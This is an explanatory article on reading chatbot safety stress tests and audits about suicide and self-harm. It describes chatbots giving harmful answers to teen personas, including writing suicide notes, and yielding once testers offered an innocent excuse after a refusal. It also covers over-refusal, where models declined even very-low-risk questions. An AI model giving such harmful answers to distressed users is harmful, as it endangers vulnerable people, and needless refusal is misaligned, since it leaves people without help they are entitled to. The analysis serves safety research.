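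The questions probably matter even more. The Center's list runs from things that many people ask for ordinary reasons, such as which foods relieve stress or whether steroids make you taller, to explicit questions about suicide. Every question counts equally towards the total. The Center also reports that only 36 of the 60 questions ever got a harmful answer through the API. Those 36 questions account for 720 of the 1,200 answers, and the researchers rated 638 answers harmful:

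638 ÷ (36 × 20) ≈ 0.89

24 of the questions never got a harmful answer in 20 attempts, while the other 36 got one about nine times out of ten on average. Whether an answer was harmful depended mostly on the question and only a little on chance, so the 53% figure largely reflects the Center's choice of questions. If the Center had tested only the questions about eating disorders, its headline figure would have been 66%, and with only those about suicide and self-harm it would have been 44%.

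Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues took their 2,044 prompts from public collections of counselling transcripts, forum posts and synthetic conversations. About 60% of the prompts showed no sign of a crisis. Across five models, between 0.26% and 2.79% of answers were harmful, but the worst model, a version of Grok, gave harmful answers to 17.5% of the messages about self-harm. These prompts are probably closer than the Center's to what distressed people write, though people may not write to a chatbot as they do to a forum.

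When ChatGPT refused a question in the app, the Center's researchers tried again, and it often answered once they gave an innocent purpose. They also accepted ChatGPT's offers of further help when they thought doing so might produce new harmful content. Ahmed told the Associated Press that the Center "wanted to test the guardrails", and told Education Week, "We weren't trying to trick ChatGPT". Both descriptions are fair, because the excuse took no technical skill and a 13-year-old could easily think of it. But a 13-year-old who gave up after the first refusal would have seen fewer harmful answers.

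Repeating each question 20 times was sensible, since a chatbot's replies vary, but it leaves some uncertainty about the 24 questions that got no harmful answer. If a question had a 14% chance of a harmful answer each time, 20 harmless answers in a row would happen about one time in 20. With 100 repetitions, the same would be true of a question with about a 3% chance. Repetition also doesn't add variety. Each question got the same kind of answer so consistently that the 1,200 answers are closer to a sample of 60.

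The Center also found that ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 45 of the 60 questions in the app and 36 through the API. The Center suggests that hidden instructions in the app may make the model more compliant. That is possible, but the app conversations also included second attempts after a refusal and everything the persona had written earlier, and either could explain the gap.

### What counted as harmful

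The Center's own researchers scored the answers, with a second researcher checking the labels and a third helping to settle disagreements. They labelled an answer harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour. This rule is broad, and an answer that met it was labelled harmful even if it included a warning. O'Brien and Ortutay, who reviewed more than three hours of the exchanges, found that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity before describing it in detail, and often gave a crisis hotline as well.

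Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues used a much narrower rule. GPT-4o mini, one of the five models being tested, scored each answer three times on a five-point scale, and an answer counted as harmful only if it got the lowest score every time. The model's scores were within one point of a human expert's 84% of the time, compared with 95% between two human experts. The differences in scoring rules and prompts probably explain most of the gap between 53% and 0.47%.

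In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues tested a scoring system with a grade between harmful and harmless for replies that are "suboptimal but low potential for harm", such as repetitive ones. A parent would want to know whether a bad result consists mostly of these replies or of ones that could get someone killed.

Some of the Center's transcripts clearly belong in the second group. A chatbot that writes suicide notes for a user registered as 13 has failed badly, whatever the right percentage is, and the Center deserves credit for showing that this could happen with an ordinary free account. The worst transcripts are better evidence than the 53% figure, but they don't support Ahmed's further claim that the failures are "deliberately designed features", because a test of what a chatbot writes can't show what its designers intended.

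The headlines then combined the two tests. The headline of *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025), an Education Week article, continues "AI Gave Them Harmful Advice Half the Time". The researchers did pose as teenagers in the app, but the "half" comes from the API test. This mistake didn't exaggerate the result, since the figure for the app was 45 of 60 questions, or 75%. Some stories also reported harmful advice within two minutes. The Center counted minutes from registration, so that number depends on which question the researchers asked first. The suicide notes came after 72 minutes.

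OpenAI replied that it was still working on how ChatGPT recognises and responds to sensitive situations, and that some conversations start out harmless and then shift. It told Education Week that ChatGPT is trained to encourage people who express harmful thoughts to talk to a professional or someone they love, and that the chatbot links to crisis hotlines. According to O'Brien and Ortutay, the company did not directly address the findings. As in the Raine case, a chatbot can refer someone to a hotline and still give harmful answers in the same conversation.

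GPT-4o is now several generations old. *Beyond Simulations* describes a later test of other models using half the Center's questions, and an audit of 20,000 real conversations.

### The RAND questions

Researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, wrote 30 questions related to suicide and asked 13 clinicians (three psychiatrists and ten psychologists) to rate how much harm a direct answer to each could do, from very low to very high risk. The clinicians rated questions about national statistics as very low risk and some questions about the lethality of methods as very high risk.

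The first study with these questions, by McBain and colleagues, appeared in August 2025 and covered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Euronews (2025) reported that all three refused to answer the very-high-risk questions directly, that ChatGPT and Claude always responded appropriately to the very-low-risk ones, and that results in the middle were mixed. Psychiatric News ran the headline *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025). 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide new study finds* led with the more alarming finding that ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions 78% of the time. All of these accounts are accurate, but "high" is the second-highest of five grades, so someone who saw only the last headline could easily miss that ChatGPT had refused to answer the very-high-risk questions directly.

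In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models the same 30 questions in March 2026. They put each question to each model 100 times in the consumer app and 100 times through the API, which gave 30,000 responses. They recorded whether each response was direct, meaning it gave specific information or guidance in answer to the question.

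A direct response is often the right one. In one question, a person says they are having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice. A reply that urges them to call a helpline and gives the number counts as direct, because it answers the question. A reply that declines to help with requests about self-harm and then mentions where to find support counts as nondirect, even though it also points to human help. Grok's app gave no direct responses to this question in 100 attempts, so anyone who reads "direct" as "harmful" would rank it safest, when it may have been the least useful to the person asking. Cantor and colleagues point out that refusing to engage can do harm.

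For the same reason, the overall figure of 69.8% direct responses means very little. Nine of the 30 questions are low-risk or very-low-risk, and a chatbot should usually answer them. Direct responses are a concern when the question is about lethality, where they made up 47.7% of responses through the API and 23.9% in the app. About two thirds of the direct responses to all high-risk and very-high-risk questions included a crisis referral, which is better than nothing, but the user still has the information.

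Directness is a crude measure, but researchers can apply it consistently. Two human raters agreed on 97% of a sample of 300 responses, and the software that classified the full set matched the human judgment 96% of the time. Harm is much harder to judge. When Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate how concerning chatbot replies were, the correlation between two clinicians' ratings of the same reply was only 0.41 (1 would be a perfect correlation). In another study, three psychiatrists who rated 360 replies agreed poorly because some gave priority to safety and others to keeping the person engaged or to cultural context. A study may therefore use a reliable measure that is only loosely related to harm, or a measure of harm on which experts disagree.

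### The app and the API

RAND's comparison of the API and the apps is much cleaner than the Center's, because the questions were identical and nobody pushed back after a refusal. Very-high-risk questions got a direct response in 24.8% of API runs and 4.6% of app runs. For high-risk questions, the figures were 80.1% and 48.4%. The apps' extra safeguards probably explain most of this gap. A headline based on API results can therefore make an app look several times worse than it is.

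API results still matter to parents because other companies build games, study aids and companion chatbots on these APIs. Cantor and colleagues give the example of a child who tells a video game character about suicidal thoughts when the game's developer has added no safeguards. They tested the API with no developer instructions, so the results for a typical product of this kind would probably fall between the two sets of figures.

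There are also exceptions to the averages. Gemini gave direct responses slightly more often in its app (76.7%) than through its API (71.0%). In the detailed results, ChatGPT did the same on the very-high-risk questions, with 35 direct responses out of 600 in the app and one out of 600 through the API. Claude's app gave none. A single question produced 125 of the 138 direct responses behind the 4.6% figure. Without that question, the app rate would be 13 out of 2,500, or about 0.5%. The fault is still serious, but it looks more like a specific gap that companies could close than a general tendency to answer.

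### Tests of whole conversations

Each RAND question is asked with no conversation before it, but people often reveal distress in pieces, between requests for other things. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether this affects how a chatbot responds. With three mental health support workers from London, they wrote a 21-message conversation in which a young person asks for help with everyday tasks such as cooking and replying to a friend. They then added five signs of distress, such as poor sleep and loss of appetite, either all in the last message or one at a time over the conversation. Two of the support workers decided how strong the chatbot's final reply should be, from gently suggesting support to setting the task aside.

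The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models. The table gives the percentage of final replies that met the support workers' standard and the percentage that at least gently suggested some support.

| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | Suggested any support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97 | 87 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68 | 59 | 91 |
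| GPT-5.5 | 59 | 3 | 71 |
| Grok 4.3 | 41 | 3 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39 | 6 | 68 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26 | 4 | 57 |

The support workers hardly lowered their expectations when the signs of distress were spread out, but four of the models did far worse. A test that puts all the signs in one message, as many do, would miss this. The two right-hand columns also show how much the results depend on the threshold. A journalist could accurately report from the same conversations that GPT-5.5 failed 97% of the time or that it suggested support 71% of the time.

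There are reasons to be careful with the 3%. Peart and colleagues scored only the last reply, so a chatbot that had responded well to an earlier sign got no credit for it. They tested the models through the API, with no added instructions and step-by-step reasoning switched off. A Claude model did the scoring, and the Claude models came out best. However, one researcher scored 80 replies without knowing which version they came from, and those scores closely matched the Claude model's.

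Other researchers let a language model play the user, so that the simulated user can react to what the chatbot writes. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for a Singapore government agency, ran 960 such conversations of 20 exchanges each. The six simulated users, from a teenager to an elderly person, were either having suicidal thoughts or explicitly planning suicide. The researchers used the public versions of the chatbots instead of APIs, which makes the results more relevant to families. They used a model to check for nine kinds of "red flag", from giving harmful instructions to playing down the user's distress.

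GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had at least one red flag in 48.3% and 46.7% of conversations, respectively. Over a 20-reply conversation, even a low rate of flagged replies can produce figures this high. If 3% of replies were flagged, independently of each other, about 46% of conversations (1 − 0.97²⁰) would contain at least one flag. Liao and colleagues therefore also counted conversations with five or more flags. The rate was 10–23% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, depending on the chatbot and the stage of the crisis, and 58–95% for the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. Grok 4.3 was as bad as the companion apps.

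The gap between companion apps and the two best general-purpose chatbots is large enough that it would probably remain under a slightly different scoring rule. Its size is less certain, partly because one of the three Character.AI characters was a "Bully Cheerleader", which the researchers chose to represent the hostile end of what the app offers. Six outside experts approved most of the definitions of the flags, but their approval doesn't show whether the scoring model applied them correctly.

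In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated users aged 13 to 17 in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. Twelve clinicians helped to design the test, which expanded 106 scenarios into 983 versions that varied in how openly the teenager talked and how they reacted to the chatbot. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the safety criteria overall, but a criterion counted as failed if a chatbot failed it in any one of a scenario's roughly nine versions. When the researchers compared particular versions with each other, the failure rates were closer to 20%.

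The failure rate fell to 24.9% when the researchers added an instruction identifying the user as a teenager and explaining how to protect them. Failures on emotional dependence dropped from 54% to 15%, but chatbots still missed indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. How often a product fails a real child depends partly on whether it recognises the child's age and what its hidden instructions contain. Researchers don't have to guess at either if they test the finished product, as Common Sense Media did with ChatGPT for Teens.

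The simulated user can also be a source of bias. Weilnhammer and colleagues instructed their simulated user to draw out failures and to stop once it had succeeded. Chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as conversations went on, partly because many conversations ended at their worst point. When the researchers replaced the models that played the user and did the scoring, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score rose from 1.02 to 1.9 but was still the lowest of the nine, so the ranking was more stable than the scores.

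### When the user turns down help

Many tests check whether a chatbot refers a suicidal user to a helpline. Nearly all chatbots now do, at least at first. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026, and 99.7% of first replies to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts recommended outside help. A study that checked only those first replies would have found almost nothing wrong.

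But people in crisis often refuse help, so the script had the simulated user turn down each referral until the chatbot stopped making them or the user had refused ten times. The average number of refusals before a chatbot stopped ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped after fewer refusals. After the refusals, the user changed the subject to medieval history, and the chatbot returned to the referral at some point in 54% of conversations.

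Nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be in urging outside help, so persistence is a poor basis for ranking them. Someone who has said no nine times may just close the app. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most persistent, asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. The chatbots that gave up sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which is more worrying than giving up because it may make a lonely person less likely to talk to anyone else. Nepal and colleagues found that only 2% of the replies urging outside help asked what was stopping the person from getting it, which a good friend would probably ask first.

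Mock and colleagues also varied the teenager's reaction. When the teenager declined outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points without the added instruction and by 1.6 points with it. When the teenager pushed back against a refusal, chatbots more often gave a mental health diagnosis (up 11.8 points) or advice about medication (up 9.7 points). Most of that increase remained with the added instruction. Teenagers often argue with refusals, so a test in which the user accepts the first answer will probably make a chatbot look safer for them than it is.

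### What such tests are good for

Much of the value of stress tests comes from researchers going looking for trouble, though critics sometimes object that this makes the tests unrealistic. Any one family is very unlikely to notice a fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations, but with hundreds of millions of users it will reach many people. If researchers didn't look for it, they would have to wait until someone got hurt. Car makers crash cars into barriers for the same reason. The share of dummies damaged in those crashes isn't the death rate on the roads, and the failure rate in a stress test isn't the failure rate in ordinary use either. Stress tests also let researchers compare products under the same conditions and change one thing at a time, which is impossible with lawsuits. Researchers could not have learned from incident reports, for example, that newer chatbots stop recommending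 help sooner than older ones.

The same features limit what a parent can learn from the tests. They don't show how often real users write such prompts, or what a real person would have done after reading the reply. Simulated users may not sound much like real ones. Clinicians rated Mock and colleagues' simulated teenagers as realistic, but no teenagers checked them. Most of the tests in this section used APIs, and companies replace their models every few months. Publishing the questions, as the Center did, lets other people check the work, but it also lets companies fix their chatbots' replies to those questions and little else.

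Few of these tests include people for comparison. Peart and colleagues describe an earlier study in which chatbots responded inappropriately to at least 20% of mental health scenarios on average, while 16 human therapists did so 7% of the time. The chatbots did worse, but the therapists' rate shows that zero is not a realistic standard. A therapist may also be the wrong comparison for a teenager who would otherwise have searched a forum or talked to nobody.

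### A checklist for reading a stress test

- Who was the invented user, and how much does the person you have in mind resemble them? Did the chatbot have any sign of the user's age?
- Who wrote the prompts, and can you read them? Would this person ever send anything similar?
- What did the researchers do after a refusal? A child who argues with refusals is closer to a test that pushes back.
- How many different prompts were there, leaving repetitions aside?
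- Did the test use the consumer app or the API? If it was the API, does this person use anything built on one?
- What did a reply have to contain to count as a failure, and who decided? Does "direct" appear in the study where the headline has "harmful"?
- Is the headline figure a share of replies, of prompts or of whole conversations, and was one bad reply enough to fail?
- What was the worst reply, and how ordinary was the conversation that led to it?
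- Which version of the chatbot did the researchers test, and when?

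## What happens in ordinary use, and how often

In the "Fake Friend" test, GPT-4o gave harmful answers 53% of the time after researchers typed a risky question. That figure is not the chance that a child who uses the chatbot will be hurt, which also depends on how often children ask such questions and how often they act on the answers. The researchers measured neither. Most children will rarely or never ask a risky question, and most who do probably won't act on the answer.

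### From a failure rate to a risk

A bad reply can injure someone only after several other things have happened. For any one kind of risky conversation, the chance that a user comes to harm in a year is roughly:

chance that such a conversation arises × chance that it unfolds as it did in the test × chance of a bad reply at that point × chance that the bad reply leads to an injury

Each is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened, and the last covers only injuries that would not have happened otherwise. Multiplying these chances gives the risk from one kind of risky conversation. A user's total risk is the sum of these products over every kind, including kinds that nobody has tested.

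A stress test supplies only the chance of a bad reply. Some invented numbers for the other steps show how much they matter. Suppose that 1% of users have a risky conversation in a given year, that 1 in 10 of those conversations goes the way the researchers' did, and that 1 in 100 bad replies leads to an injury:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.53 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000005

That is about 1 user in 190,000. Now take a teenager who already has suicidal thoughts and talks to the chatbot about them most evenings. A risky conversation is certain to arise, and the chance that at least one goes the way the researchers' did might be a half:

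1 × 0.5 × 0.53 × 0.01 ≈ 0.003

That is about 1 in 380. Both calculations use the same test result, but the teenager's risk is 500 times higher. If only 1 bad reply in 10,000 led to an injury, both risks would fall a hundredfold. A parent therefore learns more from asking whether their own child would have such conversations than from worrying whether the failure rate is 53% or 40%.

Researchers know fairly well how often chatbots reply badly to the prompts they have tested. OpenAI has published a rough estimate of how often crisis conversations arise on ChatGPT. Much less is public about how real crisis conversations unfold, because the logs are private. Nobody has measured how often a bad reply leads to an injury, and no ethics board would approve an experiment that gave distressed people bad replies at random.

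### How often people bring a crisis to a chatbot

For a long time, even OpenAI didn't know how often ChatGPT conversations showed signs of self-harm or distress. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and were not yet searching conversations for those signs. Any claim about how common such conversations were in ChatGPT's first years is therefore guesswork.

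The best estimate is still OpenAI's from October 2025, that around 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* put the number at 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users (about 560,000 people) show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so the numbers can't simply be added.

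OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer percentage, but it now has many more users. Its *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, from October 2026, gives the total as 1.2 billion. If the share is still 0.15%, about 1.8 million people a week now show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in their conversations with ChatGPT. But the share may well have changed, since people who joined in the past year may differ from earlier users.

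In the US government's 2023 survey of drug use and mental health, 5% of adults reported serious thoughts of suicide in the past year and 1.4% had made a plan. Among high school students the same year, about 20% had seriously considered suicide. Any product with a billion users will have many such people among them, even if it has no effect on anyone's mood, so an estimate in the millions isn't evidence that chatbots are making people suicidal. The estimate does show how many people a weak safeguard could fail in a single week.

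The yearly share depends on how often the same people have such conversations. If the same people have them every week, the yearly share is also 0.15%. If different people have them each week, it is 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%. The true figure must be somewhere in between. A small group in constant trouble would need a different response from a large group who each have one terrible week.

The 0.15% may also include many false alarms, as OpenAI's comparison with screening for a rare disease implies. Suppose that 1,000 of a million users are in crisis, and that a detector catches 900 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users. It would flag 1,899 people, 999 of them wrongly, so a simple count would give 0.19% when the true share is 0.1%. The 0.15% also misses some people in crisis, because it covers only explicit signs and many people just hint. OpenAI estimates that 0.05%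 of all messages contain explicit or implicit signs.

Ordinary worries are far more common than crises. Mengesha and colleagues cite an October 2025 survey in which 35% of American adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools at least once a week for mental health support. The survey and OpenAI's 0.15% estimate measure different things in different populations, but the gap is so large that most of these conversations are probably about problems like a bad week at work. The stress tests don't simulate adults who sometimes complain to a chatbot about a manager.

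### What averages hide about heavy users

OpenAI published its first report on teenage use in October 2026. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break. This is reassuring about the typical teenager but much less informative about the teenagers whom parents worry about most, because an average can stay low while a few people use the product for hours.

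If 98 of 100 teenagers use ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and the other two use it for three and a half hours, the average is 14 minutes. The two heavy users account for 30% of the total time, but a parent who knew only the average couldn't tell that they exist. The Raine family allege that Adam was using ChatGPT for nearly four hours a day by March 2025. His parents couldn't have learned whether he was a heavy user from a group average of 15 minutes.

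Two percent can also be a lot of people. According to Gizmodo's *64% of Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots*, a Pew survey found that 59% of American teenagers, about 12 million people, use ChatGPT. If OpenAI's figure holds for them, up to 250,000 American teenagers have sessions of more than three hours. Teenagers whom OpenAI's systems mistake for adults are probably missing from its figures.

An earlier study shows how uneven use can be. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) summarises the results, which came from software that recorded what young people did on their own devices between September 2024 and April 2025. Those who used AI apps spent an average of 2.37 minutes a day on them, but the median was 0.18 minutes, or about 11 seconds. (The median is the value in the middle, with half the users below it.) Three quarters of the users spent less than 0.84 minutes a day. Even if everyone in those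 three quarters had spent as long as their position allowed, they would have contributed only about 0.27 of the 2.37 minutes:

0.25 × (0.04 + 0.18 + 0.84) ≈ 0.27

The 0.04 is the upper limit of time spent by the lightest quarter of users. The heaviest quarter therefore accounted for at least 89% of all the time, and most of that probably came from a few of them. The study counted apps on young people's own devices, so it would have missed a conversation on a school laptop like the one in the Google case. It also predates most of the growth in teenage use, and the minutes have surely gone up since. Use is probably still this uneven, since that is common with apps and games.

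How often a teenager opens a chatbot is a poor guide to how long they use it. In the Pew survey, 16% said they used chatbots several times a day or almost constantly. That group would include a teenager who checks six chemistry answers in an evening and may spend five minutes in total, but not one who opens the app once at midnight and closes it at three. Contemporary Pediatrics reports that 12.5% of the young people in the device study used AI apps at night, compared with 25.5% after school. The screen-time record on a child's phone, including the times of use, is better evidence about that child than any published average.

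Heavy use raises the risk in more than one way. Someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours a day has 12 times as many minutes in which something could go wrong as someone who talks to one for 15 minutes. OpenAI has also admitted that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. And people who are lonely or distressed may be more likely to talk for hours. Averages from ordinary use therefore understate the risk for heavy users by much more than the difference in minutes would suggest.

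There is less evidence on how heavy use affects people. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the same article that Khaleej Times ran, mentions troubling findings about heavy users from a study by OpenAI and an MIT lab. The study, released in March 2025, followed nearly 1,000 people for four weeks, and those who used ChatGPT most tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may just as easily have led to heavy use as resulted from it. The study gave OpenAI's safety researchers the idea of encouraging people to take breaks during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company dropped the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

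ChatGPT now shows reminders to take a break. OpenAI says that in nearly half of the teenage conversations in which one appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. The reminders may have had an effect, but many conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway. Measuring the effect would require a comparison with similar conversations that had no reminder. The teenagers who most need a break are probably overrepresented among those who carried on.

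### Tests and real conversations with the same chatbot

Finding out how risky conversations go in practice requires reading real ones. In *Beyond Simulations* (January 2026), Stamatis and colleagues did so for Ash, a chatbot built for mental health, after running it through four published tests. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. That is a reason to read the comparisons with competitors sceptically, though few people outside the company could have obtained the conversations.

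Ash has two layers of protection. The company trained the language model on psychotherapy data and examples labelled by experts, and the model is supposed to recognise risk and refer the user to a crisis line. A separate classifier reads the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources when it detects a risk of suicide or self-harm. The researchers tested the model without the classifier and compared it with three OpenAI models, which they accessed through the API.

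One of the tests used 30 questions from *The Illusion of AI Safety* (2025), another report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The researchers asked each question 100 times, then followed up by claiming an innocent reason for asking. The table gives the percentage of answers that a language model judged harmful.

| Questions | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.4 | 12 | 44 | 29 |
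| The same, with an innocent purpose | 10 | 13 | 54 | 23 |
| Eating disorders | 8.4 | 18 | 58 | 54 |
| The same, with an innocent purpose | 18 | 34 | 83 | 52 |
| Drugs and alcohol | 9.9 | 31 | 54 | 45 |
| The same, with an innocent purpose | 8.8 | 45 | 69 | 43 |

A newer version is not necessarily safer. GPT-5.2, the newest of the three OpenAI models, gave harmful answers to the plain questions more often than GPT-5 did on all three topics, and more than twice as often on suicide and self-harm.

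Ash did much better than the others on the plain questions. But its rate for suicide and self-harm rose from 0.4% to 10% when the researchers gave an excuse, not far below GPT-5's 13%. A teenager could easily think of an excuse, so the 10% is more relevant to a parent than the 0.4% in the study's abstract.

Stamatis and colleagues also used the RAND questions. Ash gave direct responses 11% of the time overall, and never to the high-risk questions, while GPT-5.2 answered those directly 56% of the time and GPT-5 34%. But Ash gave direct responses to the very-low-risk questions only 5% of the time, while all three OpenAI models always did. Some of Ash's good results therefore come from rarely answering any question about suicide directly, which makes it easy to do well on a test but can frustrate a student or a worried relative.

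Every model was close to perfect on the other two tests. One contained unmistakably dangerous requests, and in the other the researchers tried over several messages to talk the chatbot into giving information about suicide or self-harm. So in the same study, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 29% of one set of questions about suicide and self-harm and to almost none of another. Neither result shows how often its users get such answers, because that depends on what they type.

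The audit of real conversations covered 10,000 sessions from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their transcripts. A language model screened each session four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Psychologists then read the sessions that the model had flagged but Ash's classifier had not.

| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
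| Sessions the language model flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, sessions the classifier had caught | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sessions the psychologists reviewed | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Sessions in which they confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed sessions with no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In 77 of the 80 confirmed sessions, Ash itself had given the user crisis resources even though the classifier had missed the risk. One user, for example, had invented a code of shapes and colours for suicidal feelings. The classifier didn't react to the code, but the model understood it and offered help. Three sessions remained in which the user got nothing from either layer, and there are at least three ways to turn that number into a percentage:

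- 3 out of 20,000 sessions is 0.015%.
- 3 out of the 800 flagged sessions is 0.38%.
- 3 out of the 80 confirmed sessions that the classifier had missed is 3.75%.

The abstract gives 0.015% and 0.38%. Stamatis and colleagues define their main measure as the share of clinician-confirmed risk sessions in which the user got no crisis resources, and 3.75% fits that definition best. All three figures are correct, though the largest is 250 times the smallest, so a company that wanted to reassure people and a critic could each quote an accurate figure that suited them.

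A parent whose child sometimes self-harms would want to know how often Ash offers no help when there is a real risk. The 0.015% figure is far too low for that purpose, because most of the sessions it counts involved no risk. The 3.75% figure is too high, because it leaves out the 456 sessions that the classifier flagged, in which the user would have seen a banner. If all of those involved a real risk, the failure rate would be 3 out of 536, or about 0.56%. The rate therefore lies between 0.56% and 3.75% for the risks that the language model and the psychologists recognised. Nobody knows how many others they overlooked, so the researchers are right to call their estimate a lower bound.

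Three misses are also too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. A chatbot with the same underlying rate could by chance have had one miss or seven. The count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a fifth of these percentages to about three times them.

The table does not show that Ash improved between September and December, because sessions were selected for review differently in the two months. In September, a session went to the psychologists if the language model flagged it in any of its four readings, but in December the model had to flag it in at least three. Borderline sessions were therefore much less likely to reach a psychologist in December, and all three of September's misses were borderline. In one, the user mentioned self-harm only through an ambiguous abbreviation at the very end. In another, the user promised Ash to contact someone but got no helpline number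 until two sessions later. In the third, Ash calmed the user down without mentioning a helpline, though the user had received crisis resources a week earlier and received them again three days later. That user wrote afterwards that the urge to self-harm had gone away.

None of the three seems to have involved dangerous advice. This is good news about Ash, but the audit was narrow. The psychologists checked only whether crisis resources appeared, so they would have passed a session that gave a helpline number alongside harmful advice. The audit's 0.015% is the rate of missing referrals, while the test's 10% is the rate of harmful answers, so comparing them can't show that the test exaggerated the danger.

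The audit also gives a rough idea of how often risk arises in this kind of product. If the classifier's alarms were all correct, about 3.5% of the September sessions involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. This is far higher than any rate OpenAI has reported for ChatGPT, as expected, since most people use ChatGPT for other things.

No maker of a general-purpose chatbot seems to have published an audit like this one. The closest is OpenAI's claim that its October 2025 update reduced replies that fell short of its standard by about 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI gave this estimate alongside its figures for real traffic but did not publish the rate before the update. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%, and a parent might reasonably feel very differently about those two chatbots.

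### Counting cases, and estimating the ones nobody reports

Incident databases contain too few separate cases to make up for what the companies don't disclose. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matches for 2025 in the OECD's database, but these came down to three cases, in which four people were harmed. The eight matches for 2024 came down to one case.

The number of matches rose almost tenfold, but a rise from one case to three could easily be chance. ChatGPT's weekly users also grew from about 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, so incidents should have risen roughly sixfold even if the product had become no more dangerous per user.

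Mengesha and colleagues also used a three-step calculation based on other sources to estimate the total number of conversations about suicide and self-harm, including those that never reach a database.

1. They estimated how many Americans use a chatbot each week. They took ChatGPT's worldwide users, assumed that 18% were in the United States, and scaled the result up for other chatbots by using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gave about 34 million users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
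2. They assumed that 0.15% of those users have a risky conversation each week, as OpenAI had estimated for ChatGPT. This gave about 4 million risky conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. They assumed that chatbots handled 60% of these conversations poorly until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million poorly handled conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

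The share of risky conversations that chatbots handled poorly therefore fell from 60% in 2024 to about 33% in 2025, while the number they handled poorly rose by two thirds. A headline could have correctly said either that chatbots were getting safer or that they were failing more people. The falling share is more relevant to a parent deciding about one child, because the child's risk doesn't depend on how many other people have signed up. A government deciding whether to regulate would care more about the total.

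Yearly totals also hide what happened within 2025. On the same assumptions, there were about 31,000 poorly handled conversations a week in January 2024:

34 million × 0.0015 × 0.6 ≈ 31,000

By December 2025 there were seven times as many users, but the weekly number was slightly lower:

243 million × 0.0015 × 0.08 ≈ 29,000

In between, the weekly figure must have climbed to well over 100,000 in the summer of 2025, before the assumed failure share dropped. So the total for 2025 was higher than for 2024 mostly because of the first seven months. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a year.

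The researchers are also fairly modest about the overall result. They allowed each estimate of harm to be wrong by a factor of two and each estimate of exposure by a factor of 1.5, then repeatedly drew random values within those margins. In 58.6% of the draws, use rose and the failure rate per conversation fell. In 9.8%, both rose, and in the remaining 31.6% the direction was unclear. A result with less than a 60% chance of being right under their own assumptions shouldn't change many decisions.

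The weakest assumption is the share of conversations that went badly. The percentages come from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, which the company warned don't represent ordinary use. Mengesha and colleagues applied them to every risky conversation on every chatbot, including the many in which a person says plainly that they feel suicidal and the chatbot gives a helpline number. The real totals are probably well below 2.4 and 4 million, perhaps a tenth of those figures or less, though nobody outside the companies can say.

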